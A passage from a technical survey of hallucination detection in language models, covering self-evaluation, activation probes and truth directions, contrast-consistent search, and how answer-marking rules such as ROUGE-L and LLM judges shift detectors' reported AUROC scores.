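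Before training, Qwen2.5 3B claimed to know the answer to 23% of the questions it got right and 15% of those it got wrong, calculated from the reported results. After training, the figures were 71% and 31%. Its claims became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, slightly surpassing those of GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one measure, but it also claimed to know the answer more often when it was wrong.

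Park and colleagues tested whether the models had merely learned which topics are usually easy by teaching them invented facts before training them on TriviaQA. The TriviaQA training also improved the models' judgements about whether they knew these invented facts.

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. On questions close to the training data, the predictions followed the models' true accuracy. In other domains, they followed consistency, meaning how far a model concentrates its probability on one answer. The models learned to track consistency early in training and accuracy later.

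These findings are compatible with the gains that Park and colleagues report on new data, because consistent answers are more often right. But they limit the claim that language models mostly know what they know. The evidence for that claim is good when models have been trained on similar questions or given worked examples of them. On unfamiliar questions, if a model's prediction of whether its answer is right follows how consistent its answers are, it will miss the same errors as a detector that compares samples.

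### Self-evaluation in the three test cases

When a model guesses at a date and its sampled answers conflict, showing it five of those dates in the prompt should lower P(True), the probability it assigns to any one of them being true. Differences in wording should cause little trouble, since the model judges the claim in each answer, and "Mary Shelley wrote it" makes the same claim as "Mary Shelley".

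An error that the model makes repeatedly is harder to detect this way. If a model answers "Sydney" because its training text often implies that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the same text may lead it to judge the answer true. Showing it five sampled answers that are all "Sydney" could even raise P(True), the probability it assigns to the answer being true. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not distinguish the truth from what people say, and that self-evaluation may not correct errors learned by imitating people.

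Some repeated errors may still be detectable. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated on TruthfulQA when it could see the answer options, so the options may have drawn out knowledge that an open question would not. Stated confidence also did better than agreement among samples for four of the five models that Tian and colleagues tested on TruthfulQA. They measured a system's average accuracy as it answers the questions it is most confident about first and gradually adds the rest. GPT-4 scored 0.62 with stated confidence and 0.46 with agreement, though its two scores on TriviaQA were almost equal.

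The comparison is inexact because the two methods could choose different answers to the same question. TruthfulQA had also been public for two years, so the models may have learned to be cautious about its kind of question. GPT-4 gave lower confidence on TruthfulQA, but its calibration error with one guess was still 0.35, compared with 0.02 on TriviaQA.

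## Reading correctness from the model's internal activations

When a model always answers "Sydney", comparing its samples does not reveal the error, and the model may rely on the same mistaken association when asked to check its answer. However, its internal activations may contain information about the answer that does not appear in its text. These activations are vectors computed at each layer, so a network with 32 layers computes 32 of them for each token, often of 4,096 numbers each. Researchers use probes to look for information about the answer in these vectors.

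### How a probe works

To build a probe, researchers choose a layer and a token, such as the 16th layer at the last token of a sentence. They run the model on many labelled texts and save the vector $h$ that it computes at that position. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

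Suppose a vector had only two numbers, 1.0 and 2.0, the weights were 1.5 and −0.5, and the constant $b$ was 0.2. The total would be 1.5 − 1.0 + 0.2 = 0.7, and $\sigma(0.7)$ is about 0.67. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is high for texts labelled true and low for texts labelled false, while the language model stays unchanged. A detector can use $1 - p$ as its error score. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and $p$ rises as a vector moves along it.

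A trained probe adds almost no computation, because the model has to compute the activations anyway. P(IK) works similarly, but the whole model is trained along with the part that outputs the probability.

Papers on probes often merge three different targets.

| What the probe predicts | Text that produces the activation | Training label | Correct output for a repeated "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|---|
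| Whether a given statement is true | A statement someone else wrote | True or false | False |
| Whether the model's own answer is right | An answer the model generated | Right or wrong under a marking rule | Wrong |
| Whether the model is uncertain | The question or the model's answer | How much sampled answers differ in meaning | Not uncertain |

A probe for uncertainty can be perfectly accurate about "Sydney" and still be no help in catching the error.

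### Finding a truth direction without labels

Most probes need labelled examples. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which was designed to work without them, partly because people may be unable to label the answers of very capable models. The method relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

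The program takes a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". It records the model's activations for both versions. These differ in an obvious way, since one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove that difference, the program subtracts the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector and does the same for "No". It then fits a linear probe that gives each version a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No", by minimising the average of this loss over all the pairs:

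$$L = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second, the confidence loss, is zero when either probability is zero.

| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
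| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The confidence loss prevents a probe from outputting 0.5 for everything, and the consistency loss prevents it from outputting zero for everything. The last two rows have the same loss, so the method can separate the true versions from the false ones but can't identify which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored each test both ways and kept the higher accuracy, so no score could fall below 50%.

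They tested six models on ten datasets. The averages below leave out T0 because it had been trained on nine of the ten datasets.

| Method | Uses labels | Mean accuracy | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own answer, adjusted so that half are "Yes" | No | 67.2% | 56.0% |
| Contrast-consistent search | No | 71.2% | 61.7% |
| Linear probe trained on labelled examples | Yes | 83.7% | 78.1% |

The search beat the models' own answers by four points but fell well short of the labelled probe. Of the six models, only GPT-J is built like the models that now answer questions, which write text one token at a time. On GPT-J, the search scored over 16 points below the labelled probe.

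Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of the search applied to its activations rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The activations still seemed to separate right answers from wrong ones even as the model gave more wrong answers. The unfamiliar format may have caused the drop, since correctly answered questions had a similar effect.

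In any case, the results provide little evidence about factual memory. The ten datasets include judging whether reviews are favourable, sorting news by topic and completing stories, and Burns and colleagues class only one of them as question answering. A direction that separates "this review is positive" from "this review is negative" may not separate true from false statements about capital cities.

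### Labelled true and false statements

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) assembled 6,084 plain factual statements on six topics, mostly by filling in sentences with values from tables. For example, they made a true statement by giving hydrogen its own atomic number ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1") and a false one by using the number from another row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). For general science, they had ChatGPT write well-known facts and their opposites, which two people checked.

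Their classifier, called SAPLMA, is a small neural network with three hidden layers. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed just by learning facts about the test topic. The table gives its accuracy at the best layer of each language model. Half of the statements are true, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Test topic | OPT 6.7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
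| Cities | 81% | 92% |
| Inventions | 73% | 89% |
| Chemical elements | 62% | 69% |
| Animals | 61% | 78% |
| Companies | 81% | 87% |
| Scientific facts | 68% | 83% |
| Average | 71% | 83% |

Azaria and Mitchell compared layers on the test topics themselves, so the best layer's score is slightly inflated. The same classifier trained on representations from BERT, a much smaller model, averaged only 54%, so the wording of the statements can't explain most of the result. OPT also averaged 54% when it was prompted with labelled examples and asked to judge the statements itself. When the training labels were shuffled at random, accuracy on the training data dropped from 86% to 62.5%, so the classifier was not simply memorising.

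These errors were constructed, though, and few models would write that hydrogen's atomic number is 34. Azaria and Mitchell also tested SAPLMA on 245 sentences that OPT had generated itself, about half of them true. The AUROC was 0.76 at the best layer, which had changed from the 20th to the 28th for reasons they couldn't explain. With the usual threshold of 0.5, SAPLMA rated most of the sentences true and its accuracy was 64%. Accuracy rose to 71% after they used some of the sentences to choose a higher threshold. GPT-4, working from the text alone, classified 84% of the same sentences correctly.

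### Truth directions

If activations contain a single direction for truth, a probe trained on one kind of statement should work on quite different kinds. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested this on Llama 2 models with simple statements about city locations, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, and with versions of statements containing "not".

Marks and Tegmark first looked for where the 13-billion-parameter model represented whether a statement was true. They ran it on a prompt asking whether "The city of Toronto is in Canada" was true and saved its activations. They then ran it with "Chicago" in place of "Toronto" and substituted the saved activations one at a time, recording how far each substitution moved the model from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". The influential activations were over the city's name, over the end of the statement and its full stop,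 and just before the verdict. They took their vectors from the activations over the full stop.

Their probe uses the difference between two averages:

$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$$

Here $\mu^{+}$ is the average activation for the true statements and $\mu^{-}$ is the average for the false ones. Ordinary training fits the boundary that best divides the examples, which may tilt the direction to avoid interference from an unrelated feature. The difference between the averages is calculated without fitting a boundary.

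Probes trained only on comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", correctly classified over 95% of the Spanish translations with the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter models. Larger models also appeared to have a more general representation of truth. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true statements for "larger than" was opposite to the direction for "smaller than", but in the 70-billion-parameter model the two directions were the same.

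Marks and Tegmark then added the truth direction to the activations for false statements and subtracted it for true ones. A score of 0 meant that the model's verdict did not change, and 1 meant that the verdict was as confident as for statements that really had the opposite truth value. They took the direction from statements about cities and their negations and tested it on statements about Spanish translations in the 13-billion-parameter model. It scored 0.85 for making false statements pass as true and 0.97 for the reverse. A direction from an ordinary trained probe scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although the two probes classified the translations about equally well. A probe's accuracy is therefore not a reliable measure of whether the model uses the direction the probe has found.

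### The model's own answers and the token that matters

People who use a detector mostly want to check answers the model has generated, not statements from a researcher's list. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on four models' own answers across ten datasets, with each answer marked right or wrong.

The models could answer freely, so a reply might read "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city…". Earlier probes usually took the activation at the last token, which may be part of a remark about something else. Orgad and colleagues took it at the exact answer, "Hartford", which they defined as the words that, if changed, would change whether the reply is correct. The activation there can reflect the answer itself, whereas a probe at the end of the question can't distinguish two different answers because the model has not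 yet produced either. Finding the exact answer takes an extra step, and where no simple rule worked, they used a language model to extract it.

The table gives AUROC on TriviaQA. "Instruct" marks versions with further training to follow instructions.

| Error score | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
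| Probe at the last token of the reply | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Probe at the last token of the exact answer | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Lowest token probability in the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

Moving the probe to the exact answer made the most difference for Mistral 7B Instruct, raising the probe's AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85. P(True) scored between 0.57 and 0.73 across the four models.

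On TriviaQA, the probe trained by Orgad and colleagues outperformed the other methods only for the two instruct models, although they describe its advantage as consistent. For the other two models, the lowest probability among the answer's tokens did just as well, without any training. This may be because instruction training distorts the output probabilities more than the information behind them, as it seems to do with calibration. The probe's gains were clearest on other kinds of task. On Winobias, which tests whether a model follows gender stereotypes when it works out whom a pronoun refers to, the probe scored 0.92 for Mistral 7B Instruct, while no probability measure exceeded 0.59. After comparing many detectors, Li and colleagues later came to a similar view, that access to a model's internals raises the best scores but doesn't guarantee a reliable gain.

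### Weak transfer between tasks

Unlike Marks and Tegmark's probes, which transferred well between kinds of statement, probes for models' own answers did not transfer well between tasks. Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on all the others. Most scores were above 0.5, but this is weak evidence of a shared signal for truth, because they counted a reversed ranking as a success and so no score could fall below 0.5. The probes also scored little better than a simple measure based on the answer tokens' logits. On a new task, a probe was mostly detecting low confidence that could already be read from the output.

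Probes did transfer between some tasks that need similar skills. They transferred between TriviaQA, HotpotQA (whose questions combine several facts) and questions about film roles, and between different tests of common sense. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several "skill-specific" signals rather than one general signal for truth.

This is consistent with Marks and Tegmark, who deliberately excluded question answering and used statements that the models were very likely to understand. A network might represent the truth of statements like "The city of Paris is in France" in one consistent way but have no common signal for whether it has solved a sum or resolved a pronoun correctly. A detector's probe is therefore best trained on the kind of question it will be used on. Orgad and colleagues suggest that more varied training data could help, as it had in *Truth is Universal*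 (2024), a study of truth directions that followed Marks and Tegmark's.

### Right answers the model does not give

Orgad and colleagues also tested whether the activations could be used to find a right answer when the model usually gives a wrong one. They sampled 30 answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and used the probe to select the one with the highest estimated probability of being right. This improved accuracy on all three tasks. On TriviaQA, Mistral 7B Instruct's accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points for some groups of questions, including those where the model gave the same wrong answer in at least half of the samples but the right answer at least once.

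The size of these gains partly reflects how they sorted the questions. In that last group the most common answer is wrong by definition, so choosing it scores zero and almost any other choice would do better. They also report a large gain for a group defined as questions for which the model never produced the right answer. Choosing among those samples could not have helped, so the gain is probably mislabelled and belongs to the neighbouring group, in which the right answer did appear.

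Even so, the probe chose well where the model showed no preference for the right answer. Orgad and colleagues take this to mean that a model can encode the right answer and still generate a wrong one. They suggest that training a model to predict likely text may override whatever promotes truth. Part of the probe's success may also come from its training on up to 10,000 marked answers, from which it could have learned what right answers to trivia questions tend to look like.

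### Semantic entropy without the samples

Probes can also reduce the computation needed to measure uncertainty. In 2024, Kossen and colleagues proposed semantic entropy probes, which estimate semantic entropy from the activations of a single pass instead of from sampled answers. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), a paper on probes for longer text, reports that semantic entropy probes were competitive with the sampling method but somewhat less accurate.

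The probe saves computation when it is in use. Training it still requires someone to sample several answers to each training question and group them by meaning, but only once. Nobody has to mark the answers right or wrong, because the label is the entropy. This makes the probe easy to train for a new subject that has questions but no answer key.

It also means the probe can't catch errors that semantic entropy misses. Even a perfect probe would give the repeated "Sydney" a score of zero.

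### The objection from negation

Levinstein and Herrmann objected in 2023 that probes had not been shown to detect truth at all. As Marks and Tegmark report it, the empirical part of their case concerns SAPLMA and the word "not". It can be set out in four steps:

1. Adding "not" to a simple true statement makes it false, so a probe that detects truth must reverse its output.
2. SAPLMA fails to generalise to statements containing "not".
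3. Some other feature must therefore separate the true statements from the false ones in its training data. One candidate is how closely the things named are associated, as Paris is with France.
4. High accuracy on such data is then no evidence that the probe detects truth.

Strongly associated words can form a false statement, such as "The city of Paris is not in France." Marks and Tegmark say contrast-consistent search has similar problems, especially with models that write one token at a time.

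Their own experiments answer much of this for larger models. Training on statements together with their negations made a probe more accurate on other negated statements, as expected if the added examples cancel out the effect of association. They also trained a probe to separate likely from unlikely text, using text that made no factual claims. It did well on ordinary Spanish translations, where truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95, but worse than chance on sets where false statements tend to be more probable, such as the negated translations, where the correlation was −0.89. A probe that works on both kinds of set must be using more than plausibility.

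The reply covers simple statements that follow a template. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested SAPLMA and other probes on altered versions of statements, using the layer that had worked best on the originals. It concluded that representations of truthfulness "rely on superficial resemblance". If so, a probe may become unreliable when a user phrases a claim in an unfamiliar way, even if the model has the fact right.

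### What would count as a belief

Levinstein and Herrmann also object on conceptual grounds. A probe's accuracy on true and false statements can't by itself establish that the probe reveals what a model "believes", though researchers sometimes describe it that way. Truth may coincide in the test data with another property, such as being commonly believed or easy to verify. A feature may also be present in the activations without affecting what the model does, in which case there seems little reason to call it a belief.

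The experiments that added and subtracted the truth direction address the second point, since changing the activations changed the model's verdicts. But the direction from likely and unlikely text also changed the verdicts, with scores of 0.70 and 0.54 in the 13-billion-parameter model, even though the probe that used it was poor at telling true statements from false ones. Marks and Tegmark could not explain this. The fact that a direction affects the model's verdicts therefore doesn't prove that it represents truth.

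The paper acknowledges that its experiments can't separate truth from what people commonly believe, because they used only uncontroversial statements. This distinction doesn't matter for most purposes, but it determines whether a probe can catch an error that the model repeats from its training text. A probe that detects common belief would accept "Sydney" as the capital of Australia if the training text treats it as the capital.

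### The objection from prominent features

Contrast-consistent search has a further problem because it uses no labels. Once the method has removed the difference between "Yes" and "No", the most prominent remaining feature is not necessarily knowledge. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) describes this problem, and *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) summarises it.

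This happens because the loss is zero whenever a probe gives one version of each question a probability of one and the other a probability of zero, whichever version is true. Suppose every question in a set comes with a remark such as "A student thinks the answer is Yes", and the student is right half the time. One version of each question agrees with the student and the other disagrees, so a probe that detects agreement has a loss of zero, just like one that detects truth. Subtracting the averages doesn't remove agreement, because the student says "Yes" to some questions and "No" to others. The probe that the search finds then depends on which feature stands out more in the activations.

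Burns and colleagues had argued that few features in a language model satisfy these consistency conditions, and that truth is a prominent one. As evidence, they showed that using the direction in which the paired activations varied most gave 70.1% accuracy, almost as high as their full method. But this only shows that truth, or something close to it, was prominent in the data they used, and the student's remarks could change how prominent it is.

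*Cluster-norm* addresses this by sorting the activations into clusters and normalising each one separately. In the example, suppose one cluster holds all the questions to which the student says "Yes". Every "Yes" version in it agrees with the student, so subtracting the cluster's average removes agreement and leaves truth. This works only if the clusters happen to follow the unwanted feature. Using a few labelled examples would be more direct, and labels are available for most short factual questions, though not for the questions that Burns and colleagues ultimately had in mind.

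### Could a probe catch the repeated error?

A probe trained on right and wrong answers could in principle flag "Sydney", because its training target doesn't depend on whether the model's answers vary. This would work only if the activations behind "Sydney" differed from those behind a correct answer such as "Paris". They might differ if the model had also learned that Canberra is the capital but the association with Sydney was stronger. If the model had learned only that Sydney is the capital, the activations might look the same as when it recalls a fact. Cheang and colleagues take this position in the title of a paper cited in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026), writing that internal states "mainly reflect knowledge recall rather than truthfulness".

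Orgad and colleagues provide some indirect evidence by training probes to predict which pattern a model's 30 sampled answers to a question would follow. The AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for recognising questions that drew more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for those that drew the same wrong answer at least half the time. These scores measure how well a probe distinguishes one pattern from all the others, not correct answers from wrong ones. Still, the activations evidently contain much clearer signs of scattered guessing than of repeated error. This fits Tan and colleagues' finding that probes, too, lose accuracy on repeated errors.

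*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It tested 12 models on four question sets and blocked the flow of information from the key words of the question to see how a probe's predictions changed. In some cases the predictions depended on that flow, and in others they relied on the generated answer itself. A probe that relies on the answer might recognise an odd or invented name, but "Sydney" is the name of a real and famous city and is wrong only in relation to the question.

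A convincing test would use only questions to which the model gives the same answer every time, right or wrong. The right and wrong answers would then be equally consistent, unlike those in Tan and colleagues' tests, and no one could tell them apart by the model's uncertainty.

The probe could still succeed by recognising hard questions. To rule this out, the experimenter can have the model process "Sydney" and "Canberra" as answers to the same question and check which one the probe rates as more likely to be right. This brings back the problem of constructed text, since the model would not have written "Canberra" itself. A probe that only tracks how probable the model finds each answer would rate "Sydney" higher, so a higher rating for "Canberra" would be evidence that the probe detects something beyond probability. The training questions should come from other subjects, because otherwise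 the probe may have learned about capitals from its labels. If it still picked the right answer well above half the time across many such questions, the activations would contain information that the model's answers do not.

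## How answers were marked, and how the scores held up

A detector's AUROC depends on the labels that mark answers as right or wrong, as well as on the detector's error scores. A program usually assigns these labels, rather than people. When researchers changed that program, some detectors lost more than half of their advantage over chance.

### Three marking rules

The simplest rule is exact match, which accepts an answer only if it matches the reference answer word for word, usually ignoring capitals and punctuation. In the varied-wording case, this rule accepts the four answers that read "Mary Shelley" and rejects the other six. Semantic entropy is zero for that question, so each rejection counts against the semantic entropy method. The looser version used for PopQA accepts any answer that contains the reference. It would accept all ten wordings, but also the wrong answer "It was Percy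 Shelley, not Mary Shelley".

A second rule measures word overlap, most often with ROUGE-L, a score developed for judging summaries. The program finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both the answer and the reference, though not necessarily side by side. If that sequence has $\ell$ words, the answer $m$ words and the reference $n$ words, the score is

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2\ell}{m+n}$$

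An answer counts as right if its score is above a threshold. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) used 0.3, which they attribute to Farquhar and colleagues' work on semantic entropy.

The third option is to give a language model the question, the reference and the answer, and have it label the answer. Janiak and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, which labelled each answer "correct", "incorrect" or "refuse". In one of the worked examples in its prompt, a full sentence about who plays Iron Man counts as correct, although the reference is only the actor's name.

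### What word overlap gets wrong

The table applies the ROUGE-L formula to five answers. The last three come from Janiak and colleagues.

| Reference | Answer | ROUGE-L | Mark at 0.3 | Correct mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary Shelley | The English writer Mary Shelley wrote Frankenstein and published it in 1818 | 0.29 | Wrong | Right |
| 14 March 1879 (Einstein's date of birth) | 15 March 1879 | 0.67 | Right | Wrong |
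| 1813 | Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813 | 0.15 | Wrong | Right |
| Relief (something a topographic map shows) | Elevation | 0 | Wrong | Right |
| 24 episodes | 23 episodes | 0.50 | Right | Wrong |

The first answer has 12 words and shares two with the reference, so it scores 4/14. An answer that contains the whole reference passes only if its word count is less than about 5.7 times the reference's. With a one-word reference, the answer can have at most five words. If the invented bridge opened in 1894, "The bridge opened in 1894" would pass with 0.33, but "The Calder Street Bridge opened in 1894" would fail with 0.25.

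Janiak and colleagues found that this penalty for length was ROUGE's most common error. Answers longer than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3, whether or not they were true.

Wrong answers pass as correct most easily when the reference is a full sentence, as in TruthfulQA. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" shares five of its six words with "The capital of Australia is Canberra", so it scores 0.83.

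### The same answers under two rules

To see how much the marking method mattered, Janiak and colleagues marked the same answers by word overlap and with GPT-4o-mini. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answered about 11,600 questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SQuAD without being given any passages to read. The prompt called for answers as brief as possible, but the models often gave longer ones.

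The marking rule strongly affected the models' apparent accuracy. On Natural Questions, word overlap marked 7.8% of Mistral's answers correct, while the judging model marked 39.0% correct. On TriviaQA the figures were 29.0% and 64.8%. When the prompt included five examples of brief answers, the TriviaQA figures were closer, at 53.8% and 69.7%.

Three people also marked 200 of Mistral's answers to Natural Questions. Each rule flagged 95.7% of the answers that people considered wrong, but word overlap also flagged many right answers. People agreed that an answer was wrong in only 40.1% of the cases flagged by word overlap, compared with 73.6% of those flagged by the judging model. Janiak and colleagues deliberately included many answers on which the two rules disagreed, so these percentages don't apply to an ordinary set of answers. The sample can't have consisted entirely of such disagreements,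 although their appendix suggests it did. Only one rule flags the answer when the two disagree, so they couldn't each have caught 95.7% of the errors.

Chen and colleagues found separate evidence, while building TRIVIA+, that low overlap is a weak sign of error. To find likely errors, they kept questions on which a large model's answer had a ROUGE score below 0.1, then collected answers to the same questions from two other models. When people checked the answers from all three models, they found that only 35% were hallucinated. However, the filter had used only the first model's answers, and the labels show whether a passage supports an answer rather than whether the answer is true.

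The next table gives the mean AUROC over Janiak and colleagues' three question sets, with no examples in the prompt. Perplexity is the average log-probability per token, rescaled. EigenScore measures how much activations vary across sampled answers, while effective rank and LogDet measure the spread of activations within one answer.

| Error score | Llama, word overlap | Llama, judging model | Mistral, word overlap | Mistral, judging model |
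|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Effective rank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |
| Number of tokens in the answer | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

The paper's most quoted result is a 45.9% drop in perplexity's score, from 0.852 to 0.584, with Mistral on Natural Questions. Janiak and colleagues calculated that percentage by dividing the drop by the lower score. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31.5%, though perplexity lost about three quarters of its advantage over chance.

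With Llama, three of the six detectors scored slightly higher under the judging model than under word overlap. The change in ranking matters more for choosing a detector. Semantic entropy ranked below EigenScore on both models under word overlap, but it was the best of the six on both under the judging model. It also stayed ahead of length-normalised entropy, the measure it was designed to improve on.

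More elaborate automatic measures were no better than ROUGE as substitutes for the judging model. Janiak and colleagues compared ROUGE with BLEU, BERTScore, SummaC and UniEval by how well their raw scores separated the answers the judging model marked right from those it marked wrong. With no examples in the prompt, ROUGE did best, with an AUROC of 0.878 for Llama and 0.825 for Mistral. Part of the problem may therefore be the fixed threshold. Lowering it would accept some long correct answers that are now rejected, but it would also accept more wrong ones.

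### Answer length in the marks and in the detectors

Mistakes in marking can make a detector look better than it is if they are related to its scores. Take six answers to questions whose references have two words:

- three right answers, with 2, 14 and 16 words
- three wrong answers, with 3, 12 and 15 words, none of them in the reference

A detector that uses word count as its error score correctly orders four of the nine pairs of one right and one wrong answer, for an AUROC of 0.44. ROUGE-L gives the two long right answers 0.25 and 0.22, so a threshold of 0.3 marks them wrong and leaves only the two-word answer marked right. The other five answers are all longer than that one, so the AUROC rises to 1, although the answers and the detector are the same.

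Several detectors correlate with answer length strongly enough to benefit in this way. In Janiak and colleagues' experiments, EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, and effective rank's was 0.76 and 0.80. The scores of these two detectors also fell considerably on both models when the marking changed. Semantic entropy had weaker correlations with length, at 0.44 and 0.63. When answers were marked by word overlap, answer length predicted Mistral's errors better than every detector in the table.

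Janiak and colleagues also repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers without changing their content. When answers were marked by word overlap, the AUROC on Natural Questions rose from 0.852 with no repetition to 0.964 with four repetitions.

Wrong answers still tended to be longer when the judging model marked them, so the link between length and error is not only an artefact of the marking. When the prompt included example answers, a detector could do fairly well by measuring the average length of the ten samples.

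| Error score, judging model, examples in the prompt | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of ten answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |

On Mistral, average answer length did nearly as well as semantic entropy and better than perplexity, although it needed the same ten samples as semantic entropy. A new detector's score is therefore weak evidence for its method unless it beats the score from answer length.

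How well length predicts errors depends on the prompt. When Janiak and colleagues asked for concise answers, wrong ones were on average more than twice as long as right ones. When they asked for long answers, the two had almost the same average length, and accuracy fell from 69.7% to 60.4%. Janiak and colleagues conclude that length contributes to errors. Another possibility is that longer answers make more claims and so give the judging model more to reject.

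### Errors made by a judging model

Models used as judges also make mistakes. Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, compared GPT-4's verdicts with human labels on five sets of responses. They used weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for each label, weighted by how common the label is. GPT-4 averaged 0.74, compared with 0.50 to 0.56 for random guessing. Its lowest score was 0.66, on HaluEval's question answering. Of the measures they tested, only GPT-4 agreed consistently with people. Most of the responses came from dialogues with a supplied text. Comparing a short answer with a reference is a different task and should usually be easier.

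The effect on a detector depends on which answers the judging model gets wrong. Suppose a share $a$ of the answers labelled wrong are really right, and a share $b$ of those labelled right are really wrong. If these mistakes are unrelated to the detector's scores, the measured AUROC is

$$A_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (1 - a - b)(A_{\text{true}} - 0.5)$$

If 10% of each group were mislabelled at random, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.85 would measure 0.78. Random mistakes move every detector's score towards 0.5 without changing the ranking, as long as the test is large enough. Mistakes related to an answer's length, wording or how plausible it sounds can raise some detectors' scores and lower others'.

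A judging model might, for example, accept a common misconception because it has learned the same one. The reference in the prompt makes this unlikely for "Sydney", but it could happen when the reference is unfamiliar or looks mistaken. The judge would then mark a wrong answer as right, and a detector would get credit for giving that answer a low error score. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that their judging model has biases but did not test whether these favour particular detectors.

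Refusals also need a label. With examples in the prompt, Llama declined to answer 692 of 3,610 questions from Natural Questions and 924 of 4,150 from SQuAD. Janiak and colleagues counted these refusals as hallucinations, which made them about 27% of the errors counted on each dataset. A refusal makes no false claim, so under this rule a detector could score higher by recognising phrases such as "I don't have enough information", without finding any factual errors.

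Human labels also contain mistakes. When Chen and colleagues trained 18 people to mark TRIVIA+, each was right only about 77% of the time. When two agreed, they were right 89% of the time. The passages were often long, which made the work harder than checking a name against a reference. In response, Chen and colleagues collected up to six labels per sentence in the first round of marking. They also found that labelling mistakes in training data harmed detectors more when the mistakes depended on the example than when they were random.

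### Sixteen detectors under one procedure

Separate experiments also use different models, prompts and samples, so better marking alone does not make them comparable. In OpenHalDet, Li and colleagues tested 16 detectors on the same stored answers from each model. For each input, they saved a main answer, five samples taken at a temperature of 1, the token probabilities and the activations. GPT-4o-mini labelled each main answer as correct, hallucinated or an abstention.

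The table gives the average AUROC over their question-answering sets for some of the detectors covered in earlier sections.

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA, trained on activations | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.809 | 0.740 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.810 | 0.658 | 0.648 | 0.729 |
| Perplexity | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| Self-evaluation, as in P(True) | 0.716 | 0.685 | 0.769 | 0.739 |
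| Stated confidence | 0.685 | 0.630 | 0.619 | 0.644 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.661 | 0.697 | 0.647 | 0.625 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.657 | 0.710 | 0.595 | 0.609 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 0.555 | 0.538 | 0.582 | 0.617 |

SAPLMA did well on all four models, but it had an advantage over perplexity and semantic entropy, which use no labels. Li and colleagues split each dataset into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, so SAPLMA was trained on labelled answers from the same dataset as the test questions. Probes often transfer poorly between tasks, so SAPLMA's score is a better guide to how well it works on familiar kinds of question than on new ones.

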